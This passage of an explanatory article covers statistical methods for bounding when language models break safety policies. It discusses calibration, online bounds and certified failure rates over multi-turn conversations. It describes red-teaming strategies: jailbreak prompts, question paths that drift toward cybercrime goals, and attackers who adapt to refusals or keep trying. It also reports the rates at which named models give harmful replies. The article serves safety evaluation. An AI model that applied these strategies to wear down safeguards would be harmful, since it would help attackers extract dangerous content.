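where n is the number of calibration prompts. For about 19,900 prompts, the number in their main experiment, and δ = 5%, the last term is 3.2 percentage points if γ is 1. If γ is 10, it is 17.6 points, and a nominal guarantee of 90% becomes one of about 72%. The measured coverage was much closer to the target than this worst case.

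### Measured coverage

The main experiment used RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of 99,442 sentences. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model from Meta, received the first half of each sentence and completed it. An automatic classifier then labelled each completion as toxic or not. Davidov and colleagues targeted 90% coverage and repeated the calibration five times on the same split of the data.

The optimized method's coverage stayed close to 90% at every budget, with little variation between runs, and its bounds became longer as the budget grew. The naive method gave invalid and unstable bounds at small budgets. Without calibration, the regression model's bounds were valid on this data but shorter than necessary. On synthetic data they were too long and coverage fell below 90%, which is a good reason to calibrate even a model whose bounds appear valid.

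The budget in these comparisons covers only calibration. Training used 500 responses for each of about 49,700 prompts, or roughly 25 million of the 30 million responses in the experiment. Generating that many responses is feasible with a small model, but hardly for long conversations with a large one.

The cap M, which was below 2,400 responses at every budget, also limits what the method can establish. At the 90% level, the bound for a prompt with one unsafe response in 23,000 would already reach the cap, so the method could not distinguish that prompt from one with an unsafe response in a million.

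The event was a completion that a classifier labeled toxic, and Davidov and colleagues treat those labels as the truth. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the calibration works, but it does not show when a chatbot first breaks its policy in a conversation.

### An average over prompts

The 90% guarantee is an average over prompts like those in the calibration set. Suppose 99% of prompts are ordinary and 1% are attacks, and the bounds hold 90.5% of the time for ordinary prompts but only 40% of the time for attacks. The average is 90%, which satisfies the guarantee even though most of the bounds for attacks are wrong.

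Davidov and colleagues also warn that 90% coverage is not guaranteed among prompts selected for their especially high or low bounds. This is a serious restriction in practice, because an operator would naturally want to reduce the safety checks on the prompts with the highest bounds.

### Budgets that depend on the conversation

In a multi-turn test, the first few turns often show which conversations are worth continuing. A fixed limit makes no use of this information. The tester can use it if they decide at random whether to continue each conversation, with known probabilities of continuing, and include those probabilities in the weights.

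In the example with 100 similar prompts, the tester could continue with all 20 borderline prompts and a random quarter of the other 80. The first group then has a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 4. On average the test finds 8 failures in the first group and 0.5 in the second, and 8 + 0.5 × 4 gives the correct miscoverage rate of 10%. Only 40 prompts have to continue past the tenth response. Feldman and Romano (2026) take up dynamic budgets for multi-turn evaluation in *How Many Iterations to Jailbreak?*

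A bound can also use the conversation so far. If L is 4 at the start and the conversation has not failed after turn 5, the original bound is no longer useful. *History-Aware Conformal Prediction Sets for Censored Time-to-Event Outcomes* (2026) calibrates a new prediction at a chosen time, using the history up to then and only the cases that have not yet failed. The guarantee applies to survivors at one fixed time, so an operator who recalculates the bound at every turn and acts on the most alarming result would need a stronger guarantee.

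### Bounds for a stream of tasks

Maor Lotan, Feldman and Romano (2026), in *How Efficient Is Your Agent?*, drop the requirement that all tasks come from one unchanging distribution. Their method, PROBE, receives tasks one at a time and updates its bounds after each one. The event is success, such as fixing a software bug, and PROBE gives an upper bound, U, on the number of interactions the agent should need to succeed.

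Before each task, PROBE calculates a bound, U, and decides at random whether to run the agent up to U. It lengthens later bounds when the agent misses the bound and shortens them when the agent meets it. When PROBE doesn't run the task, it uses a model's estimate of the chance of a miss, and it uses the tasks it does run to correct for errors in these estimates.

Suppose PROBE runs a quarter of the tasks, and the model estimates a 20% chance of a miss when the true chance is 10%. The feedback is 0.2 for a task it doesn't run, 3.4 for a miss and −0.6 for a success. The average is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × (0.1 × 3.4 − 0.9 × 0.6) = 0.10, which is the true chance. A bad estimate therefore makes the feedback noisier but does not bias it.

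Maor Lotan and colleagues tested PROBE on software repairs, medical document searches and instruction following, with a target of covering 90% of the true times. The uncalibrated predictions covered too few in the first two settings. A simpler online method covered too many, and its bounds were longer than necessary. PROBE came closer to 90% with shorter bounds. In the reported runs on document searches and instruction following, the budget averaged 25 interactions per task over 1,000 tasks.

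The theorem's guarantee is weaker than these results. After 1,000 tasks, one of its terms subtracts at least 7.8 percentage points from the coverage guaranteed at 95% confidence, even if PROBE runs every task to its bound. If PROBE may do so with a probability as low as 10% for a task, the term subtracts 24.6 points. Another term can cancel this loss but is not guaranteed to.

Maor Lotan and colleagues suggest using such bounds for unsafe behavior and policy violations as well. An upper bound would help a tester decide how long to run a test to reveal a failure. An operator who wants assurance of safety needs a lower bound, because an upper bound of 50 turns still allows a violation at turn 1. The experiments do not test a lower bound. An upper bound is also useless for conversations that would never fail, since their failure time is infinite.

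### Certified bounds over a set of conversations

In *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?*, Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) bound the probability of failure within a fixed number of turns. They specify a procedure for generating conversations at random, sample 50, and calculate a confidence interval for the share with at least one catastrophic reply. The interval, which they call a certificate, applies to all the conversations the procedure could generate, not just the 50 sampled.

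The researchers took 68 harmful goals from HarmBench, 28 in chemistry and biology and 40 in cybercrime. For each goal, they collected 100 related but less harmful questions and linked those with similar meanings. They generated conversations in four ways. The first picks questions at random and has a 20% chance of adding a jailbreak prompt to each. The second follows a path of linked questions, and the third follows a path that ends close to the harmful goal. The fourth tends to move closer to the goal after an answer and further away after a refusal. GPT-4o judged the replies.

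The table gives the 95% intervals for cybercrime. Each end is a median over the goals.

| Model | Random, some jailbreak prompts | Linked path | Path ending near the goal | Adapts to refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0.0–7.1% | 0.1–10.6% | 0.1–10.6% | 0.0–7.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8–20.5% | 12.3–37.1% | 19.5–46.7% | 19.5–46.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.6–31.4% | 22.9–50.8% | 30.9–59.7% | 31.8–60.7% |
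| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.4–66.3% | 26.4–54.8% | 43.2–71.8% | 39.3–68.2% |
| Mistral Large | 65.2–89.2% | 40.3–69.1% | 53.3–80.5% | 56.5–83.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.1–93.5% | 47.2–75.3% | 54.3–81.3% | 54.3–81.3% |

Nova had no failures in 50 conversations, which gives an interval of 0.0–7.1%. The upper end is higher than the rule of three gives because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error on each side. Testing a model in 50 conversations can be enough to show that it is dangerous, as it was for DeepSeek-R1, but 50 is far too few to show that a model is safe.

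The intervals also depend heavily on the procedure used to generate the conversations. Claude has its lowest risk, and DeepSeek its highest, when the procedure uses random questions and jailbreak prompts. A certificate for one procedure therefore gives no bound for another.

Wang and colleagues argue that fixed tests underestimate the risk. For DeepSeek, the lower end of the interval exceeded the failure rate for single questions by more than five percentage points in 157 of 160 cybercrime cases. It exceeded the failure rate for fixed five-question conversations by that much in only 22 cases, so most of the gap with single questions probably arises because a conversation gives the model several chances to fail.

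### Changing users and adaptive attackers

All the guarantees except PROBE's require future conversations to come from the same distribution as the tested ones. In the example with 1% attacks, coverage falls from 90% to 80.4% if the share of attacks rises to 20%. The operator would not notice this drop from the bounds, because the method still gives each prompt the same L.

The operator can crudely correct the zero-failure bound for future conversations unlike anything in the test by assuming that all of them fail. If up to 5% of future conversations may be of this kind, the bound on the overall 20-turn risk rises from 0.99% to 5.9%. This is pessimistic, but it requires no knowledge of what the new users will do.

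PROBE can adjust to new users only after it has observed some of its errors. Its guarantee is an average over the whole stream, so a target of 90% over 1,000 tasks allows 100 misses. All of them could come in the last 100 tasks, after a new group of users arrives.

A test bound is harder to apply to an attacker than to a changing population, because the attacker looks for conversations that fail. Suppose 0.5% of possible conversations break the policy. A test of 300 random conversations has a 22% chance of finding no violation, in which case the tester would report an upper bound of 1%. An attacker who tries 500 random conversations has a 92% chance of finding at least one violation. The 1% bound is correct for a single conversation, but an attacker who can keep trying is still likely to succeed.

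Real attackers also learn from the replies. NWQuantum's *How catastrophic is your LLM?*, a plain-language account of the certification method, describes the method's adaptive version as an approximation of adversarial steering. The approximation is rough because the simulated attacker reacts only to refusals and chooses from 100 prepared questions. In the cybercrime results, the adaptive version did about as well as the path that simply ends near the goal.

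*Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark with 21 scenarios, uses a language model as an attacker that reads the earlier replies and changes its approach. Its attacks succeeded in 0–1% of cases when only the first round counted and in 8.3–19.0% over 15 rounds. The defending model treated each round as a new conversation, so the history could not have weakened it. Repetition may explain much of the increase, since 15 independent tries with a 1% chance each would have a 14% chance of at least one success. Whatever the cause, a bound on the success rate calculated from the first round would be far too low for the whole attack.

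In the benchmark, three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone. A test in which one attacker never succeeds therefore bounds the risk only from that attacker, at that number of attempts. To support a broader claim, a tester has to sample from several attackers and give each the largest number of attempts a real attacker is likely to have.
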